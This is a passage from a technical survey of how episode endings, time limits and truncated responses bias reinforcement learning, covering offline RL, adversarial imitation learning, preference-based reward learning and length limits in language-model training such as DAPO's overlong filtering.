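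*Offline Reinforcement Learning at Multiple Frequencies* (Burns, Yu and colleagues, 2022) showed that even with correct discounting, values spread at different speeds through data with different step lengths. Bootstrapping passes value back one step per update, so values spread more slowly when steps are shorter. In the paper's illustration, an agent walks along a row of seven cells towards a goal worth 10 points. One version moves one cell per step and the other up to two, with discount factors to match. After three rounds of updates, the two-cell version has the correct value of 5.3 for the farthest cell, while the one-cell version still has 0. A network that learns from both kinds of data receives contradictory targets for the same state until the slower values catch up.

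Their remedy lets each target look equally far ahead in time. Instead of using one reward and then the value estimate, an *N-step return* adds up N rewards first:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(N−1)r_N + γ^N V(s_N)

For recordings at 20, 10 and 5 ms, the researchers set N to 1, 2 and 4, so every target covers 20 ms. They compared this with mixing the data unchanged. The experiments used conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm, with five random seeds. In the door task, the score is the percentage of runs in which the robot opened the door. The numbers for the door and kitchen tasks are frame skips.

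| Task and step lengths in the data | Simple mixing | Matched look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (5, 10, 20 ms), average | 53.3 | 78.2 |
| Door (1, 2, 5, 10), average | 75.2 | 92.5 |
| Door, tested at 1 | 5.7 | 87.5 |
| Door, tested at 10 | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Kitchen (30, 40), average | 14.7 | 27.3 |

Most of the gain in the door task came from the shortest step, and results for the longest step were slightly worse. When Burns and colleagues used the largest N for every recording, learning was slower on the pendulum task and the kitchen robot's final score was lower, while the door task result was about the same.

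In the door task, a constant discount factor of 0.99 worked best at every step length, although the formula gives different ones. The episode limit was always 500 steps, so the pendulum had 10 seconds at 20 ms per step but only 2.5 seconds at 5 ms. Scores can therefore be compared fairly only between methods run at the same step length. The method also assumes that the step length is recorded and stays constant throughout an episode. Correct boundaries matter more with a longer look-ahead, because a sum over four steps is more likely to run into the next episode.

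### Judging a policy from runs that timed out

Stored runs are also used to measure how good a policy is. Wang and colleagues measured how much a time limit distorts this evaluation in their study of robot arms, which transfers value estimates from successful runs to similar moments in timed-out ones. They tested cloth folding and two simulated tasks, putting a bowl on a plate and fitting a square nut over a peg. In each dataset, half the runs succeeded and half timed out. The simulated tasks had 200 runs for training and 100 for testing, while the cloth task had 150 and 20.

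The success score is the share of moments in successful runs at which the method predicted that the robot would finish within the time it actually took. The failure score is the share of moments in timed-out runs at which the method predicted that the robot would need longer than a standard time for the task.

| Task | Time limit (steps) | Success score: full method | Success score: one-step targets | Success score: averaged returns | Failure score: full method | Failure score: averaged returns |
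|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 250 | 98% | 77% | 70% | 92% | 99.9% |
| Nut | 200 | 73% | 59% | 56% | 89% | 93% |
| Cloth | 300 | 64% | 24% | 20% | 92% | 99% |

The gain was smallest in the nut task. The policy there had never learned to recover from a dropped nut, so many of its time-outs were real failures. People folding cloth by remote control fumbled and tried again, and the time limit often ended their episodes before they finished.

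More data did not remove the bias, because each new time-out introduced the same error into the standard method. As the number of cloth recordings grew from 50 to 150, the full method's success score rose from 44% to 64%, but the score with averaged returns fell from 24% to 20%.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method. The standard methods gave every timed-out run a large penalty at the end, which is harsher than a value of zero. A version of one-step learning that left out the penalty and the final step would have been a stronger baseline. However, the failure score favours the standard methods, because it rewards pessimism about every timed-out run, including those where the robot was about to succeed.

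### Robots that stay upright for the wrong reward

Episode boundaries can also make an offline algorithm look better than it is. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained agents on D4RL data after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The Hopper still learned to hop, and with the ATAC algorithm it often did much better than the policy that had produced the data. In a few cases it did better than an agent trained on the true reward. It also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged it to.

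"Survival instinct" is a metaphor for the combined effect of the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms are usually *pessimistic*, meaning they give low values to actions that lead to situations missing from the data, because the outcomes there are unknown. When a Hopper falls, its episode ends and the data stop. An agent that avoids situations missing from the data therefore avoids falling, whatever the reward.

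This helps only if long episodes are also good ones, a pattern that Li and colleagues call *length bias*. In one of the Hopper datasets, an episode's score was almost proportional to its length. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, where all episodes last 1,000 steps, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that produced the data or a simple imitation of it. The effect was also weaker in datasets that mixed many policies, because those contain more ways to stay upright without going anywhere.

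For the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the terminal transitions from the Hopper and Walker2d data. When rewards are reversed, most steps have negative reward, and a termination worth zero would have let the agent avoid those penalties, as it did for Kobayashi's pendulum. Without those transitions, a fall has no recorded outcome, and a pessimistic algorithm can assign it a low value. The result therefore depends on how the data represent endings as well as on which episodes are long.

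The effect also appeared in tasks where shorter episodes are better. The researchers generated 110 runs for each of 15 robot-arm tasks. Successful runs ended in a termination, which an algorithm can treat as a state that lasts forever, while unsuccessful runs timed out after 500 steps, with no data beyond that point. Two of the most pessimistic algorithms, given wrong rewards, generally matched or beat imitation of the data. Across the whole study, the researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Some combinations failed, and conservative Q-learning, for instance, almost always failed on Walker2d.

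Li and colleagues suggest using wrong rewards as a control experiment. They measure how much a dataset helps by itself with the ratio

J* / (J* − J_wrong)

where J* is the best return anyone expects on the task and J_wrong is the lowest return among agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of these agents still gets 80, the ratio is 5. If it gets 20, the ratio is 1.25. A high ratio means that a good score on the dataset says little about whether an algorithm can use the reward at all. The same control would be useful for a learned reward, which could otherwise get the credit for behaviour that comes from where the recordings stop.

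## What episode endings reveal to a learned reward

When nobody can write a good reward function by hand, an algorithm can infer one, called a *learned reward*, from demonstrations or human preferences. Researchers usually test these algorithms on standard tasks, hiding the true reward during training and using it afterwards to score the agent. But they often keep the rule for ending episodes. Because the task's designers wrote that rule with the goal in mind, it can reveal the goal.

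### One bit of information

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. If the reward is any positive constant, the best policy is to keep the pole up, because the agent earns more in a longer episode. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car gets out of the valley, so any negative constant makes the fastest way out the best policy. The true reward per step is a constant +1 in CartPole and −1 in MountainCar. According to the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from demonstrations and preferences, learning a single bit (the sign of the reward) is therefore enough to solve either task.

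This is the *termination leak*. It resembles the case of the Hopper that stayed upright when trained on wrong rewards, but it requires neither a pessimistic algorithm nor stored data. An algorithm that succeeds because of the leak may have learned nothing useful for a task whose endings are less informative.

Like the end flag, Gym's "info" dictionary can reveal how an episode ended. Dsouza (2022) points out in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* that the dictionary shows whether an episode timed out, and that some robot environments add an "is_success" entry.

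### Survival bias and termination bias

Some algorithms are biased towards rewards of one sign before any training. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is a popular method that uses a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a given action in a given state came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with D, so the agent learns to act more like the expert.

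Several formulas increase with D, and they differ in sign. Suppose the discriminator is untrained and gives D = 0.5 everywhere, and the agent can end the episode at step 10 or at step 100. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward per step | Possible sign | Reward at D = 0.5 | Total if the episode ends at step 10 | Total if it ends at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.69 | 6.9 | 69.3 |
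| log D | Always negative | −0.69 | −6.9 | −69.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula favours the long episode and the second favours the short one, although the discriminator has no information about which is better. Discounting at γ = 0.99 narrows the gap, to 6.6 against 43.9, but does not change the order. Favouring long episodes is called *survival bias*, and favouring short ones is called *termination bias*.

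Training the discriminator does not necessarily help. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes an expert who moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the agent goes from state 2 back to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 0 for the backward step, 0.5 for each step from state 1 to state 2, and 2/3 for the step to the goal. With the always-positive formula, the rewards are 0, 0.69 and 1.10. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. The discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as non-expert, but the detour still has a higher return because the agent is rewarded twice for moving from state 1 to state 2.

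Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent could score from the bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so the always-positive formula gave a constant reward that didn't depend on the demonstrations. A Hopper trained this way scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It did better than *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for each upright step, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about as much.

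The bias can also differ between implementations of the same algorithm. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced two tiny tasks to detect it. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode. Every step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The paper tested three implementations of GAIL, using 15 random seeds and demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. Testing on only one task would have made some implementations look much better at imitation than others.

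### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Both biases arise because the absorbing state has a reward of zero. Zero has a clear meaning when a designer writes the whole reward function, but it is arbitrary when the other rewards come from a discriminator. If those rewards are all positive, zero is the lowest reward the agent can receive, and if they are all negative, it is the highest.

Kostrikov and colleagues therefore have the discriminator score the absorbing state too. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds a number to every state that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and sets all the absorbing state's other numbers to zero. Each terminated episode, whether the expert's or the agent's, gets an extra transition from the absorbing state to itself. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the discriminator learns to associate the absorbing state with the expert,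 and the absorbing state's reward rises. If the expert never falls but the agent often does, that reward drops.

In the earlier example, the absorbing state would also have D = 0.5 and give a reward of 0.69 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the return would be 0.69/(1 − 0.99), or about 69, whether the episode ended at step 10 or step 100. Kostrikov and colleagues found that using a formula to add this infinite sum to the final reward was much less stable than letting the critic learn it.

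The method adds the extra transition only after a termination, so it depends on correct labels for how each episode ended. If the software recorded time-outs as terminations, an expert who walked until the time limit would appear to have chosen the absorbing state.

The main test of the correction used a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a given block as fast as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset. The agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrations when it was trained with the always-positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, but it learned quickly with DAC.

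On average, DAC also needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as earlier methods, but that gain came from reusing old experience.

### The neutral reward

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) proposes a simpler correction. It leaves the absorbing state's reward at zero and uses the third formula, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. With this formula, the paper proposes, the absorbing state does not need a learned reward. An earlier method, AIRL, had already used the formula, and DAC's published algorithm uses it too.

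Their argument starts with an agent one step from the goal and a perfect discriminator. Under an always-positive reward, suppose an expert action earns R and any other action earns 0. Finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one earns

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50R, so the agent should never finish. Under the neutral reward, each wrong action costs R, and the same loop earns

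−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

This is about −R/2, so finishing is better.

Jena and colleagues tested the idea in five gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode can end early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end early without the agent completing the task. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, even if the agent has not opened the red one first. DistShift ends if the agent touches lava. The table shows how often agents completed the task, over three random seeds with 20 episodes each. Agents in the rows marked "constant" trained with D fixed at 0.5, so they learned nothing from demonstrations.

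| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In Empty, a constant negative reward does as well as any method that uses demonstrations, so a perfect score there is not evidence of imitation. In GoToDoor, the same reward makes the agent head for the nearest door, which is sometimes the red one.

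DAC does poorly in GoToDoor because every ending leads to the same absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, that state adds 99 times its per-step reward to the return, so the discriminator's score for the last action before it has little effect on the return. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of DAC, built on PPO, and the original might have done better.

The neutral reward does badly on walking robots. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks, using GAIL with PPO. These are the scores for the three formulas discussed here, on a scale where 1 roughly matches the expert:

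| Task | Always positive | Always negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HalfCheetah and Reacher have episodes of fixed length, and all eight formulas scored between 0.89 and 1.11 on them. In the other four tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, and the choice of formula could determine whether the agent matched the expert or learned nothing. This is strong evidence that the endings caused the differences.

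Kostrikov and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the neutral reward's failure. An untrained agent behaves so unlike the expert that the discriminator easily identifies its actions. D is close to 0 and the neutral reward is negative at almost every step, so a robot can learn to end the episode by falling before it learns to walk. In a gridworld, the same early incentive to end the episode often leads the agent towards the goal.

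Positive rewards were not always enough either. One of Wang's reward formulas gave values from 1 to 2.7 and failed on Ant. Wang suggests that rewarding even the least expert-like behaviour with at least 1 damages early learning.

### Removing the bias leaves the leak

The imitation library's documentation accepts that DAC corrects the bias, but argues that DAC does not stop the leak and only lets every algorithm exploit it equally well.

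DAC's design supports this argument. A discriminator that used only the number marking the absorbing state could still solve CartPole. The expert's episodes would never include that state and the agent's early ones would, so ending the episode would get a low reward and the agent would learn to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the expert's episodes would include it more often than the agent's, so ending the episode would get a high reward. In both tasks, the agent could succeed without the discriminator learning anything about poles or cars. The learned absorbing-state reward, which Dsouza describes as plugging the leak, corrects the bias but still lets the discriminator use episode endings.

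Dsouza's experiment shows how much the leak can contribute. Dsouza removed the demonstrations from the discriminator's training in a version of GAIL that learns from images. The resulting network gave every image the same negative reward. In several gridworlds and simple 3D mazes, an agent trained on this reward quickly learned tasks that the ordinary version failed to learn. Dsouza suggests that trying to match the expert interfered with the leaked signal.

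The trick failed in a gridworld with lava, where a quick ending could mean success or failure. It also failed when Dsouza used a reward that stayed constant throughout training, although such a reward had worked for Kostrikov and colleagues on Hopper. The leak therefore makes a task easier but does not guarantee that an agent will solve it.

### A constant that comparisons cannot determine

Human preferences raise a related problem. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The algorithm then fits a reward function that makes those choices likely, using the formula

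P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the sums of the rewards in each clip.

The two clips in a comparison normally have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally. Suppose two three-step clips have totals of −3 and −8. Adding 2 to every reward makes the totals 3 and −2. The difference is still 5, so the predicted preference is the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the constant, however many are collected.

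The constant doesn't matter if all episodes have the same length, because it raises every return by the same amount. But if the agent can affect when the episode ends, the constant can reverse the goal, as it did for Kobayashi's pendulum. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gridworld where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

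The problem does not arise in the usual preference training of language models, where every episode is one response treated as a single step.

Algorithms have to fix some constant, often as a side effect of another setting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) shifted the learned rewards to average zero, because the comparisons did not determine the constant. In a task with endings, this would make ending attractive whenever the remaining rewards were below average. Knox and colleagues list other papers that fix the constant by limiting the range of the reward or penalising large parameters, and that do not discuss what this implies about endings.

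A constant can also enter through the training algorithm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that are penalised for departing from random behaviour. With four possible actions, the penalty at each step includes a constant of log 4, or about 1.4, multiplied by a weight. Programmers can ignore this constant if it applies forever, but if it stops at termination, it penalises the agent for staying alive.

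Knox and colleagues' remedy is to fix the reward of the absorbing state at zero and include clips in which the episode ends early. Suppose clip A reaches the goal in one step and spends two steps in the absorbing state, while clip B wanders for three steps. At −1 per step, the totals are −1 and −3, and the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers A. At +1 per step, the totals are 1 and 3, and the chance falls to 12%, so the person's choices now help identify the constant.

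In 100 randomly generated gridworlds, the usual method did worse without such clips. Its performance dropped severely when the preferences came from real people. But the remedy assumes that people assign no value to the time after an ending. Knox and colleagues doubt this is always true, because finishing one job may free a robot to start another.

They also propose a different model of preference, based on *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. Adding a constant to the reward can change which action is best, and therefore the preferences the model predicts. Leaving out clips with early endings did not noticeably harm this method. However, the algorithm has to estimate the value of optimal behaviour while it is still learning the reward.

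### Taking the endings out

Christiano and colleagues avoided both the leak and the constant-shift problem by removing variable-length episodes. In their robot tasks, a fall no longer ended the episode but brought a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so play looked like one continuous episode even though the game still restarted. When a program instead of a person made the comparisons, they added a penalty for losing in every game except *Pong*.

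They removed the endings so that, for the agent, "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do". After 700 human comparisons, the agents still nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, so the method did not depend on information leaked by the endings.

The imitation library now enforces this practice by default, raising an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its preference-learning algorithm on episodes of varying length. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from single transitions and cannot exploit episode length. Users can override the error with "allow_variable_horizon=True", but the developers do not support results obtained this way because such results would not represent real progress. A companion project, seals, provides fixed-length versions of common robot tasks and also includes the EarlyTerm tasks.

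Converting a task to fixed-length episodes can change the task. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) required fixed lengths for their method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* and modified three of their four test tasks. Their Ant keeps going after a fall. Their Lunar Lander runs for 250 steps and gets +1 per step after landing or −1 per step after crashing. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for walking off the edge. The original ends when the agent reaches the goal, but the new version lasts 250 steps and gives 5 points for each step spent at the goal.

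In the original version, the penalty for walking off the cliff equals 100 steps of delay. In the new version, the agent loses 1 point and misses out on 5 more for each step of delay, a total of 6, so the same penalty equals only about 17 steps. An agent should therefore accept more risk to save time. Brown and colleagues chose 5 points because an agent with access to the true reward learned well with that value. Dsouza also raises the problem that, in a fixed-length task, it may be unclear what an agent should do after reaching the goal.

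Joining short episodes into one long one can also leave the boundary visible. A wrapper in the seals project does this, and at first it created the same false transitions between episodes as a mishandled automatic reset. PavelCz was concerned that a learned reward could pick up on this jump, especially in games that give their reward at the end. PavelCz proposed giving the reset its own artificial step with a reward of 0, as Gymnasium's next-step mode does. The reset is then still visible, but no longer coincides with a real reward. A reviewer objected that 0 is not safe for every task, since some rewards are negative, and PavelCz suggested letting users set the value.

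### Tasks that really end

Fixed-length episodes don't suit many real tasks. A robot should stop once it has put a part in place, and it has to stop if it breaks itself. Ending episodes early also saves computing time.

Recent work on robot arms uses episode endings explicitly. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model, with a reward learned from demonstrations. In simulation, the agent entered an absorbing state when the environment flagged success. The learned reward is positive for actions like the expert's, negative for other actions in familiar situations, and zero in unfamiliar ones. The method succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of six simulated tasks.

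This is a sound way to build a robot if its success detector will also be available when the robot is in use. It is weaker evidence about the learned reward, because the success flag also gives the algorithm information about the task. Scherer and colleagues' comparison methods received −1 per step and the same kind of ending, so they had that information too, and it does not explain the learned reward's advantage.

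*Arrive and Survive* (2026) deliberately uses failures to train agents to reach goals in tasks where a mistake ends the episode and termination is the only safety signal. The standard method overestimated the chance of reaching a goal because it ignored the future steps that a failure cuts off. Correcting this improved survival and success in navigation and walking tasks. The paper lists as a limitation that the method counts an episode that times out without a failure as survival, although the agent might have failed a moment later.

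The imitation library's documentation also allows for exceptions. If the ending is trivial and the goal is complex, the leak reveals little about the task. For example, a robot hand might have to solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends if the robot falls over. Researchers should still disclose the leak. Knox and colleagues ask researchers who fix the episode length to be similarly open about it, because that choice can also change which policies are best.

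If a test keeps its episode endings, an easy control is to train the same agent twice more, once with a reward of +1 on every step and once with −1. Performance is evidence that the algorithm learned more than the reward's sign only if it exceeds the better of these two runs. In Jena and colleagues' gridworlds, the neutral reward had success rates above 90% in Empty, DistShift and RedBlueDoors, but its margins over the better constant reward were 0, 32 and 91 percentage points, respectively.

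## Length limits in training language models

When a language model learns to solve maths or programming problems, an episode is usually one response, and the time limit is usually a limit on tokens. A response typically earns its only reward at the end, for its answer, whereas a walking robot earns reward on every step up to its time-out. A response cut off at the token limit therefore has no answer to score, and developers must decide what the model should learn from it.

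### A missing answer scores as a wrong one

A grading program for maths typically looks for the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known solution. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the two match and −1 otherwise. A response that runs out of tokens one line before the right answer therefore gets the same −1 as a response that was wrong from the start.

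A length limit implicitly penalises long responses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAEC* that a truncated response cannot reliably earn a positive reward even if its reasoning so far is useful. They trained a small maths model with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. About a tenth of its responses hit the limit at first, and fewer did later. Responses became shorter early in training under every method they compared.

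Whether −1 is the right score depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If the finished model will work under the same limit, an overlong response leaves the user without an answer, so it is accurate to call it a failure. But many training limits exist only to save computing time, and developers later let the model write far more. These limits are external to the task, like the humanoid's 1,000-step limit.

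### How one truncated response affects the others

PPO is one of the two main algorithms for training language models with reinforcement learning. Its critic predicts the final score from the prompt and the text so far, and *clipping* limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

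Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

Every token in response i gets the same advantage Aᵢ.

Suppose a group has four responses. Two are right, one is wrong, and the fourth would have been right but hits the limit. With rewards of 1 and −1, the advantages are:

| Response | If the fourth could finish | If the fourth counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.58 | +1 |
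| Right | +0.58 | +1 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −1 |
| Right, but too long | +0.58 | −1 |

The fourth response's advantage changes from positive to negative, so training makes its sound reasoning less likely. The other advantages change too, and the wrong answer gets a milder penalty because the group's average reward is now lower.

Developers have four main options for a truncated response:

| Treatment | What the model learns |
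|---|---|
| Score it as a failure | To finish within the limit, even on problems that need more room |
| Add a graded length penalty | To finish with room to spare |
| Leave it out (overlong filtering) | Nothing directly from that response |
| Continue it in a later update | To solve the problem, once there is a real score |

### DAPO's two length rules

Yu and colleagues tried two of these options. Their overlong filtering *masks the loss* of truncated responses, which means that those responses contribute nothing to the policy's update. Their graded penalty, *Soft Overlong Punishment*, adds a second reward that depends on the response's length |y|:

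- R_length = 0 if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- R_length = (L_max − L_cache − |y|)/L_cache if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- R_length = −1 if |y| > L_max

L_max is the hard limit and L_cache is the length of the stretch before it in which the penalty grows. Yu and colleagues set these to 20,480 and 4,096 tokens, so the penalty starts at 16,384. Adding it to the reward for correctness gives:

| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong or unanswered |
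|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A right answer of any length scores more than a wrong one. But the penalty is 1 point for a wrong answer before token 16,384 and 2 points for running into the limit, so a model that is unlikely to finish does better to guess early.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They added their changes one after another. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Overlong filtering raised the score to 36%, a looser clipping rule to 38%, and the graded penalty to 41%. Two further changes raised it to 50%.

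Filtering gave the largest gain of any change except the last. But the experiment tested each change only on top of the earlier ones, so the gains might differ in another order. The two length rules can also work together. Filtering removes responses cut off at 20,480 tokens, and the penalty applies to those that finish between 16,384 and 20,480.

### The benefit shrinks as the limit grows

Later experiments suggest that filtering helps mainly when the length limit is tight. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems in four stages with rising length limits. At each stage, they started from the same model and compared filtering out truncated responses with giving them a negative reward.

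| Token limit | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear benefit |
| 16,000 | Smaller benefit |
| 24,000 | Almost no difference |
| 32,000 | Worse than no filtering |

At the start of the 8,000-token stage, about 30% of responses exceeded the limit. Penalising all of them would have treated many sound attempts as failures. As the limit rose, this noise became less of a problem, and it mattered more that the penalty kept responses concise.

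The researchers also tested whether a model trained with the penalty would do worse when it had more room. These are the scores after the last stage, with LiveCodeBench as a test of programming:

| Test | 32,000 tokens, filtered | 32,000 tokens, unfiltered | 64,000 tokens, filtered | 64,000 tokens, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
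| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The unfiltered model scored higher in all eight comparisons. The AIME gaps are small compared with the noise from random sampling, which alone gives an AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The gap of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 is more convincing. These results contradict the conclusion of DeepCoder's developers, who trained an open programming model, that filtering helps a model use longer limits. Skywork-OR1's developers, who trained another open model, found no clear benefit from filtering even at 8,000 tokens, so the pattern in the first table does not hold everywhere.

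*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Filtering out truncated responses helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens and very little with a limit of 20,000. The paper also found that many responses cut off at 8,000 tokens were still reasoning productively, while more of those cut off at 20,000 were repeating themselves or failing to stop. It is fair to penalise a response for repeating itself, so filtering out such responses does not protect any useful reasoning.

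The same paper reports that filtering reduced the proportion of truncated responses that were stuck in repetition, and suggests that the model became better at recognising when to stop. That may be right, but at the 20,000-token limit, filtered models also wrote longer responses than unfiltered ones. The proportion could therefore have fallen because more non-repetitive responses reached the limit, even if the number of repetitive ones did not fall.

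### Filtering still affects length

Leaving truncated responses out of training still affects response length. The model then learns only from finished responses, which under a tight limit are the shorter ones. With the 8,000-token limit in *Tricks or Traps?*, models trained this way learned to write shorter responses. Under a generous limit this selection is weaker, and training no longer does much to make the model finish before the limit.

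*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on training programming models, varied the strength of this effect. Its "conditional truncation mask" filters out a truncated response only if the answer is not incorrect and the last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a simple test for repetition. It filters only a set proportion of the responses that meet both conditions. Responses grew towards the limit faster when this proportion was higher, though filtering 30% had about the same effect on growth as filtering all of them. With heavier filtering, performance peaked earlier but at a lower level.

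Filtering can also leave too little data. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which so many responses hit the limit that the filter discarded most of the batch and learning stalled. Raising the limit solved the problem.

A low limit early in training can improve later results, though. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 during the 8,000-token stage, and the AIME 2025 score fell from 48.4 to 44.6. The next stage raised the score to 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a model that had skipped the 8,000-token stage. The researchers guess that the tight limit taught the model to reason more compactly, which left it more room for hard problems later.

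### Truncation as a deliberate penalty

Some developers use the length limit to make responses shorter. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) gave zero reward to every response over a fixed limit and used no other length penalty. Earlier attempts of this kind had made models less accurate, which *DLER* attributes to several problems with the training algorithm.

One is noise. Before training, they sampled 16 responses to each of 512 questions from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and measured the variance of the advantages at four limits:

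| Token limit | Average variance |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.32 |
| 12,000 | 0.30 |
| 16,000 | 0.29 |

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can magnify such noise. Suppose a correct answer within the length limit scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If 8 of 16 responses succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9. A response that happens to stay just under the limit can therefore have a very large effect on the update. *DLER* still subtracts the group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In this example, the lone success would then have about 1.9 times the advantage of a success in the evenly split group.

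Another problem is that the model learns nothing from a prompt when all 16 responses score zero, because every advantage is then zero. This happened with nearly half the prompts early in training, mostly because all 16 responses were too long. The remaining prompts were the easier ones, and the model learned to answer those in very few tokens. In one run with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the average length settled at about 2,000.

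The researchers corrected this by discarding prompts whose responses all had the same score and sampling new ones until the batch was full. They also loosened the clipping rule, which had been suppressing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that often begin a new line of reasoning. With these changes, the model's responses became over 70% shorter and its accuracy recovered fully.

Scoring truncated responses as failures is therefore workable when the aim is brevity. But it can make responses shorter than intended, as in the run where response length settled at half the limit. That result also makes it plausible that truncation contributes to context anxiety, although the experiment did not test for that.

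### Optimising only what gets finished

GRPO has no critic, so overlong filtering affects only the policy's update. PPO trains two networks, the policy (or *actor*) and the critic, so a programmer has to decide whether to filter the data for one or both. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) showed that filtering both changes what the algorithm optimises.

For a single prompt, let p be the probability that a response finishes within the limit and m the average reward of those that do. If π(τ) is the probability that the policy writes response τ, and R(τ) is its reward, then

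m = (1/p) Σ π(τ)R(τ)

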